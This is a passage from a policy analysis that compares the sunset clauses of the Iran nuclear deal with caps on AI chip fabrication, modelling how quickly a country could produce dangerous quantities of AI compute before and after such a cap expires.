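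Defenders also argued that delay was valuable. Breakout time was supposed to stay at about a year for a decade, and during that decade the United States could gather intelligence, Iran's politics might change, and a future president would keep every option, including force. Obama warned that without a deal, the situation critics feared in 15 years could arrive within months. But Iran could also use the delay to test better centrifuges and rebuild its economy, so the delay was most valuable if other governments used it too before the limits ended.

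The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), which defends the JCPOA as effective, suggests judging any new deal by whether it significantly lengthens the time to a bomb and allows violations to be detected early enough for a response. These criteria are sensible, but a deal can meet them at first and fail them later. The JCPOA met both in 2016 but would have failed both in 2032, based on the breakout estimates for a large commercial plant.

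A later agreement could have solved this problem, and Obama cited American arms treaties with the Soviet Union as precedents. The first agreement limiting strategic arms lasted five years and START lasted 15, and both had successors. But those treaties limited both sides, so each had something to lose if they expired. The JCPOA limited Iran's enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief, most of which Iran was due to receive long before 2031. The other parties would have needed to offer something new to get an extension. A chip agreement that capped both American and Chinese production would be closer to START in this respect.

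The record offers little support for the hope of a follow-on deal, but that hope was never fairly tested. In early 2018, the United States negotiated mainly with its European partners, while threatening to withdraw. President Joe Biden's administration later said it wanted a "longer and stronger" agreement, but its talks with Iran failed to restore even the original one. The United States had already left the deal while Iran was complying with it, and Iran asked for guarantees that this would not happen again.

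The claim that Iran would not have signed permanent limits has held up best. *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* (Davenport and Rostampour, 2026) reports that in 2026, after bombing raids on its nuclear sites and the killing of Khamenei, Iran still rejected a permanent ban on enrichment, which it regards as contrary to its sovereign right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If Iran refused under that pressure, it probably would have refused in 2015 too. The comparison is imperfect, because Iran was refusing a ban on all enrichment, while a permanent cap of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges would have let it keep a working plant. Iran's refusal also does not show that ten years was the longest cap it would have accepted. Menendez's 20 years may have been unrealistic, but 12 or 15 might have been possible.

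### How the deal ended

The Arms Control Association says that Iran was complying when Trump withdrew. Iran waited a year before it began to breach the limits in stages. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300 kg limit on its stock of enriched uranium and the 3.67% limit on enrichment. In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, which the deal had banned. All three restrictions were meant to last until January 2031. In January 2020 Iran announced that it would no longer observe the limit on centrifuges, six years before that limit was due to end, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60%.

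By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for 11 bombs by Holdren's figures. *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025), from the Washington think tank JINSA, estimated that Iran could have raised its whole stock to 90% in less than a month. Critics had feared that Iran would reach this position after limits expired in 2031, but it did so more than five years earlier, before any limit had expired.

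This partly vindicates Obama's warning about a future without the deal. Critics could reply that Iran built the stock because other governments failed to stop it, and that the deal had let it keep developing centrifuges. Both explanations may be right. It seems clear that later end dates alone would not have prevented the build-up, because Iran was already ignoring the deal's existing dates.

It is unclear whether the sunsets caused the deal's collapse. Trump named them among his reasons for leaving, so an end date can weaken an agreement long before it arrives. But he also objected to Iran's missiles, its conduct in the region and the money it had received. His negotiators later proposed limits that would end after 20 years, which suggests that permanent limits might not have kept the United States in the deal.

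Year 10 of the JCPOA ended in January 2026 with no cap in force and Iran's main enrichment plants in ruins. Nobody can know whether Iran would have expanded enrichment as far as it had planned. A few lesser end dates did arrive, and they provide some evidence about how governments behave as an end date approaches.

The Security Council's ban on arms sales to Iran was due to lapse in October 2020. The United States proposed an extension, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it, and the ban ended on schedule. The United States had weakened its case by leaving the deal. But the ban would also end automatically unless governments that had since fallen out reached a new agreement. Any cap that ends unless the parties renew it would face the same problem.

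The power to restore UN sanctions was itself due to expire on 18 October 2025. France, Germany and the United Kingdom offered to postpone that date if Iran admitted inspectors and entered talks on matters including its enriched uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Europeans said Iran did not meet the conditions. Iran reached an arrangement with the IAEA in Cairo that September, but JINSA thought the arrangement's timetable would let Iran stall until Russia took over the Security Council's presidency on 1 October.

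The three governments requested the return of UN sanctions before their power to do so expired. The sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, 30 days after the request, along with older resolutions that prohibit Iran from enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The deadline gave the Europeans a strong reason to use the power instead of keeping it as a threat, though they might have used it anyway, given how far Iran had exceeded the deal's limits.

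By then, Israel and the United States had attacked Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day war in June 2025. The strikes stopped enrichment to near-weapons-grade levels, but the Arms Control Association says key materials and technology survived. Davenport thinks most of the 440 kg is probably intact in underground stores that the strikes made inaccessible. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and began a longer war, which the association thinks did not fundamentally change the state of the programme.

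### Bargaining over a new end date

Before the war, negotiators were already discussing how long Iran would halt enrichment. In early February 2026 mediators suggested three years, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Mediators propose framework for crucial Iran-US talks this week* (2026). Iran offered to suspend enrichment for up to five years at talks in Geneva that month and repeated the offer in Islamabad in April, after a ceasefire. The United States asked for 20 years. Sanger and Pager, in *US proposes 20-year ban on Iran's nuclear enrichment*, point out that a suspension would let Iran say it had not given up its right to make nuclear fuel. They also note the political risk for Trump, who had condemned the JCPOA for its sunsets and was now proposing one.

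Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026) describes Iran's April reply only as a "single digit" number of years. A month later, Axios' *U.S. and Iran closing in on one-page memo to end war* (2026) reported that three sources expected a halt of at least 12 years, and that one thought 15 likely. By June the talks had narrowed to enrichment, the uranium stock, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026). UZA's *Eron yadroviy dasturi bo‘yicha yangi kelishuv loyihasi muhokamada* (2026), an Uzbek summary of a New York Times report, gives Iran's proposal as ten years by then. The reported positions moved towards each other:

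| Date in 2026 | United States | Iran | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 20 years | Up to 5 years | Sanger and Pager |
| May | 20 years | 5 years | Axios |
| Early June | 20 years at first, with 15 possible | 10 years | UZA |
| Mid-June | 15 years | Less than 15 years | Davenport |

Trump's public statements were less consistent. In April he told the New York Post he did not like the 20-year moratorium on enrichment, according to Torre News' *Twenty-year Iran uranium enrichment moratorium not enough* (2026). In May he said 20 years was enough if it was "a real 20 years", and complained about the level of guarantee. In a June interview with The New York Times, he suggested he would accept 15 years. Four days later, Vice President JD Vance said a final deal would bar enrichment, according to Iran International's *US says Iran deal will end enrichment, destroy uranium stocks, cap missiles*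 (2026).

The two governments had come close to the JCPOA's range of 10 to 15 years, though for a much stricter limit. Iran's original offer of five years would have ended in 2031, the year the old limits on enriched uranium were due to lapse. A 15-year halt would last until 2041. Iran would also have no enrichment plant running when the halt ended, whereas the JCPOA would have left it with several thousand centrifuges and a plan for more. Iran would have to rebuild before its breakout time fell very far.

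How long that took would depend on what Iran could do during the halt. Davenport recommends freezing centrifuge research and production as well, and limiting or ending uranium mining. Without a freeze on production, Iran could store finished centrifuges for years and install them soon after the end date. Davenport also warns that the knowledge Iran has gained since 2018 would let it rebuild quickly, even if it dismantled every plant.

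According to Axios, Iran could enrich to 3.67% once the halt ended, and the United States wanted any enrichment violation to lengthen the halt. The report mentions no limit on capacity for the later years. A limit on enrichment level alone gives little protection. By the formula used for the JCPOA, a plant with a capacity of 100,000 SWU a year could turn a sufficient stock of 3.67% uranium into a bomb's worth in about a week. Unless the parties also capped capacity or stock, a halt of 15 or 20 years would postpone the problem that critics saw in the JCPOA without changing it much.

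The memorandum that Trump and Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian signed on 17 June, after talks mediated by Pakistan, did not settle how long the halt would last. As in the JCPOA, Iran reaffirmed that it would never acquire nuclear weapons. It also agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The memorandum set no limit on enrichment, leaving that to a final deal to be negotiated within 60 days unless both sides agreed to extend the talks. The United States agreed to end all its sanctions, though officials who read the draft to journalists described waivers rather than a permanent end, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

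Even this partial agreement lasted only weeks. The ceasefire broke down at the end of June, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. On 7 July the US Treasury revoked the licence that allowed Iran to sell oil, and the United States then carried out more strikes, according to War on the Rocks. Annahar's *Why U.S.-Iran talks collapsed* (2026) reports that Trump then ended the memorandum during a NATO summit in Turkey. The 60 days ran out in August without a nuclear deal.

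Later talks concentrated on the war and the uranium stock. Under a draft framework from late October, described by ANI (2026), Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium or send it to a third country, while the United States eased sanctions in matching steps. An independent body would check compliance before each new phase. The reported terms set no length for a halt to enrichment. In November, Xinhua's *U.S., Iran reviewing proposals, differences remain* (2026) quoted Qatar's foreign ministry as saying it was seeking an interim agreement to build confidence. Iran sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's security council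 also repeated that the uranium would not leave the country.

In early December 2026 the talks were stalled, the sides were still exchanging strikes, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said diplomacy remained possible but that there was "no trust", because the United States had repeatedly started wars or broken agreements during negotiations. Trump had complained in May that Iran's guarantees were too weak. A compromise on the number of years would not resolve either complaint.

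## Breakout time from declared chip fabs before and after a cap expires

To estimate a breakout time for chips, one divides the dangerous quantity by the rate of production, as for enriched uranium. Chips add two delays. A fab that has been making something else needs time to change over, and a wafer spends months in production before it becomes finished chips. The full sum is:

breakout time = retooling delay + production time + chips needed ÷ (good chips per wafer × wafers per month)

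Industry data narrow most of these values down, and some turn out to matter much more than others.

### What goes into the formula

The retooling delay depends mostly on whether the country already makes an AI chip on the lines it wants to use. Chipmakers routinely move capacity between neighbouring processes. TSMC is converting equipment from its 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one and shifting other capacity among three generations, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Designing a chip for an unfamiliar process takes much longer: two to three years, plus one or two more to qualify the chip and raise production, according to TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as reported by 3DTested. A government preparing to break out would presumably choose a chip its fabs could already make, so other governments should plan for a delay near zero.

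The research group Epoch AI at first assumed that fabs make the logic chip about 16 weeks, or a little under four months, before shipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a newer dataset instead counts from the finished wafer and allows ten weeks from there to shipment, within a range of eight to 14. A total production time of four months would then leave only about seven weeks for the wafer's time on the production line. This seems short for a process that can involve more than a thousand steps, a figure that *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) takes from the OECD. If wafers spend three months on the line, the total is more than five months. Four months is therefore probably a little too short, but this is easy to correct because each extra month of production time adds one month to the result.

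The number of good chips per wafer depends on the chip's size and on how many come out working. An H100's logic chip covers about 814 square millimetres, so about 60 fit on a standard wafer. Epoch AI estimates that 50–85% of chips made on advanced processes work, with lower shares for larger chips, and that 95–99% survive a mature packaging method. If 85% work and 98% survive packaging, a wafer gives 60 × 0.85 × 0.98 ≈ 50 good chips, or 29 if only 50% work.

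Industry totals suggest a figure in the lower part of that range. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used $7.0 billion worth of logic wafers in 2025, or about 390,000 wafers at $18,000 each. Voronoi's *Ranked* shows the same four companies shipping about 4.4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of that year. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year, so the 2025 total was probably near 13 million H100-equivalents, or 33 per wafer. This figure is rough because some of those wafers became chips sold in 2026. A government worried about a breakout might still use 50 per wafer, because the higher number gives a shorter, and therefore safer, estimate of breakout time.

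### Why the scarcest part sets the pace

A country can finish AI chips only as fast as the scarcest of logic, memory and packaging allows. Suppose it can make logic for 500,000 chips a month but memory for only 100,000. Its output is 100,000, and doubling its logic capacity would not shorten its breakout time. Smaller inputs can also limit output. The OECD counts as many as 500 specialised chemicals in some chips, and a shortage of one can stop production.

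Logic has been more plentiful than memory or packaging in recent years. Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that the bottleneck was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory later in 2025. It expects memory to stay scarce through 2027. AI chips used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025 and nearly as large a share of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only around a tenth of advanced logic. Phones, computers and networking equipment used most of the remaining logic.

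Epoch AI estimates that fabs completed about 1.08 million advanced wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or about 360,000 a month. At 50 working chips per wafer, that is enough logic for 18 million H100s a month, but the industry shipped only about 1.5 million H100-equivalents a month. A cap on AI wafers would therefore do little to slow a country that could convert phone-chip lines, since its breakout time would depend on memory and packaging.

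This suggests capping high-bandwidth memory or packaging instead, which would also do less harm to the ordinary chip industry because both go almost entirely into AI. But a country that decides to expand may soon overcome these limits. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, and TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a forecast of 120,000–140,000 by the end of 2026. A country can also stockpile memory. In December 2024, just before American export controls took effect, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of it to Chinese customers, enough for 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors at four stacks each. A country with such a stockpile could break out without making any memory for months.

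### A worked example

Suppose the dangerous quantity is one million H100-equivalents. At 50 working chips per wafer, a country needs 20,000 wafers to reach it, or 200,000 if the dangerous quantity is ten million. This example assumes that the country needs no retooling, that production takes four months, and that memory and packaging keep up.

| Wafers per month | Breakout time for 1 million | Breakout time for 10 million |
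|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 months | 204 months (17 years) |
| 10,000 | 6 months | 24 months |
| 100,000 | 4.2 months | 6 months |

In the first column, raising capacity from 1,000 to 10,000 wafers a month shortens breakout time by 18 months. Raising it by another factor of ten shortens it by less than two. Even a small increase matters when the cap is low. Going from 1,000 wafers a month to 2,000 shortens breakout time by ten months, while going from 100,000 to 200,000 shortens it by three days. Above some level, the country has effectively as much capacity as it could use, and only the four months of production time remain. The wait for capacity falls below the production time at 5,000 wafers a month for one million chips and at 50,000 for ten million.

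Yield also matters less at higher capacity. With 30 good chips per wafer instead of 50, the breakout time for one million chips rises from 24 to 37 months at the lowest capacity, but only from 4.2 to 4.3 months at the highest. Negotiators would therefore need to know the yield quite accurately if they set a low cap, but could almost ignore it if they set a high one.

Running the formula backwards gives the largest safe cap. If detection and response again take 12 months together, breakout must take at least as long, which leaves eight months for starting wafers. The cap could then be at most 2,500 wafers a month if the dangerous quantity is one million chips, or 25,000 if it is ten million. A positive breakout margin would require a lower cap.

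Both numbers look small beside the industry's output. At 50 chips per wafer, the cap for one million, 2,500 wafers a month, would allow 125,000 H100-equivalents a month, about a twelfth of world shipments in late 2025. The cap for ten million would allow about five sixths of those shipments. Production has since grown a great deal. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped two million H100-equivalents in a single quarter of 2026, or one million about every six weeks. If total shipments have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the whole industry now needs less than a quarter to make ten million.

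The example also assumes that the production lines contain no AI wafers at the start, either because they were idle or because they were making phone chips. This favours the other governments, because a declared fab that lawfully makes AI chips already has months of them in progress. At 10,000 wafers a month and four months of production time, the lines hold 40,000 wafers, enough for two million chips. A country that seized this output from the first day would have a million chips after two months instead of six. At 100,000 wafers a month, it would need about six days. The four-month floor therefore protects other governments when the lines were idle or converted, but not when they were already making AI chips at full capacity. The second case is more likely under an agreement like MIRI's draft, which allows monitored production to continue.

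### Data centres and the training run

A country that has enough chips must still install them, power them and train a model on them before it has a working AI system. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a million H100-equivalents would need about a gigawatt. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt site is 12 months.

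The country could build a data center while its fabs made the chips, so the breakout time would depend only on whichever took longer. At 1,000 wafers a month, making the chips takes 24 months, and construction adds no time. At 10,000, making the chips takes six months, and building a new gigawatt data center could double the breakout time.

Other governments should be careful about relying on that extra time, because the country could replace older chips in its existing data centres or spread the new ones over several sites. It might also already have built large halls for ordinary commercial reasons. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from 80,000 H100-equivalents to 300,000 by June 2025. If that pace has held, the largest site at the end of 2026 has room for more than a million.

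The length of the training run is harder to estimate. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so a million of them running at half that speed would exceed the limit in about 17 minutes. A run meant to produce superintelligence would presumably need far more operations, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale becomes dangerous. Training could add days or many months to the breakout time, and it would be unwise to rely on the longer estimate.

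### What happens after the cap expires

The formula gives a breakout time for one level of capacity. After a cap expires, capacity changes at a rate that depends partly on the treaty and partly on how fast anyone can build a fab. According to Culpium's *TSMC to Musk*, Wei told investors in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full production.

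Suppose a treaty caps a country at 1,000 wafers a month, the dangerous quantity is one million chips, and the country wants to reach 10,000 wafers a month after the cap expires. If the cap ends abruptly, the country can order the whole expansion on the first day. We assume construction then takes three years and ramping up takes two. Alternatively, the treaty could raise the cap by 3,000 wafers a month every three years, or by 30% each year. Growth of 30% a year would reach the tenfold increase in about nine years. For both gradual paths, we assume the country finishes new lines just as the treaty allows them.

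| Years after expiry | Abrupt end | Equal steps | Growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 24 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| 5 | 6 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 6 | 6 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| 9 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

The abrupt end looks surprisingly good for the first three years, because the country gets no extra chips until a new fab is ready. Other governments could watch the site from the air and would have years to react. Then breakout time falls by 18 months within two years. The treaty would also no longer limit the country to 10,000 wafers. If the dangerous quantity is one million chips, that hardly matters, because most of the breakout time is already gone at 10,000 wafers. If it is ten million, expanding to 100,000 wafers would shorten breakout time from 24 months to six.

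The delay is also shorter if part of the work is already done. Zhang's *TSMC Earnings Call*, a Chinese report on the company's results for the third quarter of 2026, describes two cases. TSMC had finished building its second fab in Arizona, was installing equipment in October, and expected to start production in the third quarter of 2027, about a year later. It also announced an additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. Tainan already has a large cluster of TSMC fabs, and few other companies could match that schedule. If a fab building is finished but empty when a cap expires, breakout time could therefore drop about two years sooner. A cap that only kept finished lines idle would give almost no delay.

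If the cap rises in equal steps, the first step removes most of the breakout time. Raising it from 1,000 wafers a month to 4,000 shortens breakout time by 15 months, while the last step, from 7,000 to 10,000, shortens it by less than one month. To lose six months at each step, the parties would have to raise the cap from 1,000 to about 1,430, then to 2,500, and then to 10,000. Small early increases deserve the most scrutiny because they remove the most breakout time for each wafer of added capacity, but negotiators might be tempted to concede them first because they look harmless.

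Raising the cap steadily avoids sudden drops in the margin but still uses it up quickly. If other governments need 12 months to respond, the cap passes the critical level of 2,500 wafers after three and a half years. The margin is then negative for the remaining five years or so of the climb to 10,000.

Much depends on which growth rate the parties regard as normal, and the industry has several. Epoch AI's figures for advanced wafers rose 30% between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, so the rate in the example is realistic for recent years. TSMC says its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to *TSMC Sees No Sign of Slowing Chip Demand* (Park, 2026). The total computing power of AI chips sold has grown far faster than either, partly because each new chip is more powerful.

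| Yearly growth of the cap | Time to tenfold | Time until breakout takes only 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (TSMC's historical total capacity, roughly) | 34 years | 13½ years |
| 30% (advanced wafers in 2025) | 9 years | 3½ years |
| 150% (computing power of AI chips sold) | 2½ years | 1 year |

A clause that let the cap "grow with the industry" could therefore keep the margin positive for more than a decade or eliminate it within a year. The cap would grow fastest if the parties stated it in H100-equivalents and tied it to the market. A cap in wafers that grew by 7% would appear much safer, but better chips would make the computing power it allowed grow by more than 7%.

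### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Analysts of the Iran deal could base breakout time on a physical quantity, the uranium in one bomb, but nothing comparable exists for chips. MIRI's draft forbids groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ operations that the draft prohibits. The larger quantity in the worked example, ten million chips, is more than 600,000 times that limit. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the threshold open and examine how enforcement changes as it falls, which may happen as AI methods improve. Their approach is sensible, but a treaty would have to set a number, and that number can matter more than the length of the sunset. With tenfold growth after expiry, the breakout time in the example above is six months if the dangerous quantity is one million chips and two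 years if it is ten million.

The H100-equivalent is also a less exact unit than the separative work unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by comparing the peak number of eight-bit operations that each chip can perform. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy, since chips with the same specifications can perform differently in practice. In most of its sales estimates, the top of the range is also about twice the bottom. Inspectors in a declared fab could count chips far more accurately, but they would still have to agree on how many H100s each design counts as.

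Construction times make chips easier to control than uranium in one respect. Iran planned to triple its enrichment capacity in three years, but a country that starts a fab from nothing may not have produced any extra chips in that time. The few foreign suppliers of its equipment and materials could also cut it off during construction or even during a breakout. *The Closing Window* (2026) mentions that a new process might make AI chips without huge fabs, but describes this as speculative and notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

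The stock of installed chips is a more serious problem for a cap on fabs. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment in centrifuges before it can be used in a bomb, but a government that expels the inspectors can use the AI chips in a monitored data centre the same day. The formula should therefore count only the chips a country still lacks, which is the dangerous quantity minus the chips it can divert. If the dangerous quantity is ten million and a country already has five million, it needs only 100,000 wafers to make the rest. At 10,000 wafers a month, its breakout time is 14 months instead of 24.

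Existing stocks are already that large. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Those shares of the 20 million would be roughly 14 million for the United States and two million for China. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a lower figure for China of 1.12 million chips, counted by owner rather than by destination. By either count, China probably has at least about a million H100-equivalents.

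If the dangerous quantity is one million chips, both countries have already passed it, and no cap on their fabs could lengthen their breakout time. If it is ten million, a cap could still restrain China but not the United States. A cap on new production would matter for both only if the parties set the quantity above ten million, removed some of the existing chips, or made them very hard to divert.

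Breakout time depends partly on how many chips a country already has, which other governments may not know. Koopmanschap and Barten report that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. According to *The Closing Window*, new production is considerably easier to track than chips that companies have already sold and distributed. Inspectors could therefore know a declared fab's monthly output almost exactly and still be wrong about the breakout time by many months.

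## How the margin shrinks while the caps are still in force

Breakout time can fall even while a cap stays at the same number of wafers a month. It also depends on how many chips a country needs, how many it already has and how soon it can start extra production lines, and a cap on wafer starts holds none of these constant. A country can shorten the wait for new lines by preparing for the cap's end date. The number of chips it needs and the number it has would keep changing even if the cap had no end date.

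### Building before the end date

Finke warns that if AI developers are confident an agreement will lapse, they can use the remaining time to prepare for a larger effort afterwards, and therefore rates a fixed time limit poorly on accuracy, meaning how closely the end of the restrictions would match a real fall in risk.

Finke is discussing a cap on AI training, but chipmakers would have even more reason to prepare, because a company that wants to use a new fab on the day a cap expires has to start building it years earlier. A cap on wafer starts does not stop the company from putting up the building, ordering the tools and perhaps even installing and testing them. The Iran deal openly allowed similar preparation by letting Iran make advanced centrifuges without rotors two years before the limit on centrifuges ended.

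These preparations shorten breakout time while the cap is still in force, because a government that decides to break the agreement doesn't have to wait for the cap to expire. Suppose again that a country is allowed to start 1,000 wafers a month and needs one million H100-equivalents, and that other governments need 12 months to detect a breakout and respond. The country is also preparing lines for another 9,000 wafers a month.

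| State of the new lines when the breakout begins | Breakout time | Breakout margin |
|---|---|---|
| Construction has not begun | 24 months | 12 months |
| The building is ready and the tools are in storage | 17 months | 5 months |
| The tools are in place and tested, but idle | 6 months | −6 months |

The middle row assumes that installing the tools takes a year, as at TSMC's second fab in Arizona, and that the lines then reach full capacity immediately. If they took another year to ramp up, breakout time would be between 19 and 20 months. In all three cases, the country obeys the cap until the day it breaks out.

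A limit on tools could prevent the last two cases. MIRI's draft, for example, requires consent for each tool transfer. Finke expects negotiators might have to widen an agreement's limits to cover preparation, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. They could hardly forbid large empty factory buildings without also obstructing fabs for ordinary chips.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year between starting a project and deploying the product. A country that planned to build data centres at a hundred times its present scale after the cap expired would face about two years of extra delay, but it could spend those years on permits, power lines and buildings while the cap was still in force.

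Preparation may also make expiry more likely. Finke notes that an end date helps interested parties coordinate their efforts to influence the renewal decision. A company with a finished, empty fab would lose money every month an extension lasted, so it would probably lobby against one. Governments that saw their rivals' empty fabs might stop expecting a renewal and build their own.

### Fewer chips for the same capability

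Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations, and better chips perform more operations per wafer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, distinguishes two effects: more actors can afford to train a model of a given performance, and those who already could can reach higher performance. Only the first matters for breakout time. If the danger lies in a particular capability, the number of chips needed to reach it falls every year.

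How fast it falls is uncertain. CNAS (March 2024), a Washington think tank, estimated that the algorithmic efficiency of large language models doubles every eight to nine months, a gain of 2.5 to 2.8 times a year. The rate may well have changed since. Hardware improves more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that performance per watt has risen 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of better chips. This figure is only a rough guide for a cap on wafers, because performance per wafer may grow at a different rate. A cap in H100-equivalents would already account for better chips, but not for better algorithms.

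A threefold fall each year is therefore a reasonable round number. The table applies it to a country with a fixed cap of 10,000 wafers a month, starting from a dangerous quantity of ten million H100-equivalents, and assumes that other governments still need 12 months.

| Years under the cap | Chips needed | Breakout time | Breakout margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 24 months | 12 months |
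| 1 | 3.3 million | 11 months | −1 month |
| 2 | 1.1 million | 6 months | −6 months |
| 3 | 370,000 | 5 months | −7 months |

The margin is gone after ten months. After 25 months the dangerous quantity has fallen tenfold, which shortens breakout time as much as a tenfold increase in capacity would. A cap that grew by 30% a year would take nine years to have the same effect.

The pattern is the same at other rates, though the dates change. At the middle of CNAS's range, a tenfold fall takes about 2.4 years, or 1.8 years with the hardware gain included. If the agreement somehow slowed the fall to a halving each year, a tenfold fall would take 3.3 years.

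An agreement might slow algorithmic progress somewhat, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a faulty rule that developers used until 2022 to balance model size against the amount of training data. Finding the error took years, probably in part because it required many very large training runs, and limits on such runs would have delayed the discovery further. But the essay also suggests that the correction made little difference until training runs became huge. A government in the middle of a breakout would be doing training runs of that size, so it might benefit most from the kind of discovery that a cap delays.

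Some gains need no such experiments. The same essay credits mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a model at a time, with a two- or threefold improvement. Once researchers have published such a technique, a treaty cannot easily undo the publication. Finke similarly argues that limits on training would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

### Chips that accumulate under the cap

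A capped fab still makes chips, and they accumulate. In the earlier example, 25,000 wafers a month was the highest cap that kept breakout time at 12 months for a dangerous quantity of ten million chips. At 50 good chips per wafer, that cap allows 1.25 million chips a month, so the country could lawfully produce the whole dangerous quantity in eight months.

Whether this matters depends on how many of those chips the country could divert from monitored data centres. If it could divert all of them, the cap would be useless within a year. Suppose instead it could divert 10%, and chips last five years. The stock levels off at 75 million, of which 7.5 million are available for a breakout. The country needs only 2.5 million more, so its breakout time falls from 12 months to six.

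If the country could divert only 1.5%, breakout time would still be about 11 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, thinks the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% untracked. Guarding installed chips may therefore protect the margin more than a somewhat lower cap on new ones.

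Existing chips also matter more as the dangerous quantity falls. If that quantity started at 100 million H100-equivalents, a very high figure, and fell by the same factor of three each year, the roughly 14 million that had gone to the United States by the end of 2025 would be enough to reach it after 1.8 years, and China's two million after 3.6, even if every fab in the world had stopped.

Without a cap, stocks would grow much larger. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by December 2027. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that growth in AI computing power has slowed from 3.4-fold a year to about 2.2-fold, and projects 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography. A fixed cap would also slow growth in percentage terms. If a country has ten million chips and adds five million a year, its stock grows 50% in the first year but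 only 17% in the fifth, ignoring chips that wear out.

### Gan's model of a closing response window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how growing stocks of computing power could affect an agreement to pause AI development. The model does not include a cap on fabs. In the model, two countries stop improving their AI but continue their safety research, and the leader is six months ahead.

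If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. This is twice its original lag, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these are left to learn as the gap closes. The leader's response window is these 12 months minus any time it needs to restart its own programme. In the main example, the leader can restart at once, so the window is the full 12 months.

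Computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause, so a secret programme that begins later has more chips. After one year of compliance, catch-up time falls to 8.61 months, and after two years it falls to 5.74 months, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

To see when this would undo the agreement, Gan compares how much monitoring the countries need with how much they would accept. The intensity of monitoring, m, is the average number of findings per month that it would produce against a cheater. The first condition, the deterrence bound, is that cheating must not pay:

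m ≥ ln[(breakout payoff − race payoff) ÷ (cooperation payoff − race payoff)] ÷ response window

In the example, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that attempts it, cooperation is worth 2.5, and an open race is worth 1.0. The logarithm is then ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. With a window of 12 months, deterrence requires at least 0.032 findings a month, and a shorter window requires a higher rate.

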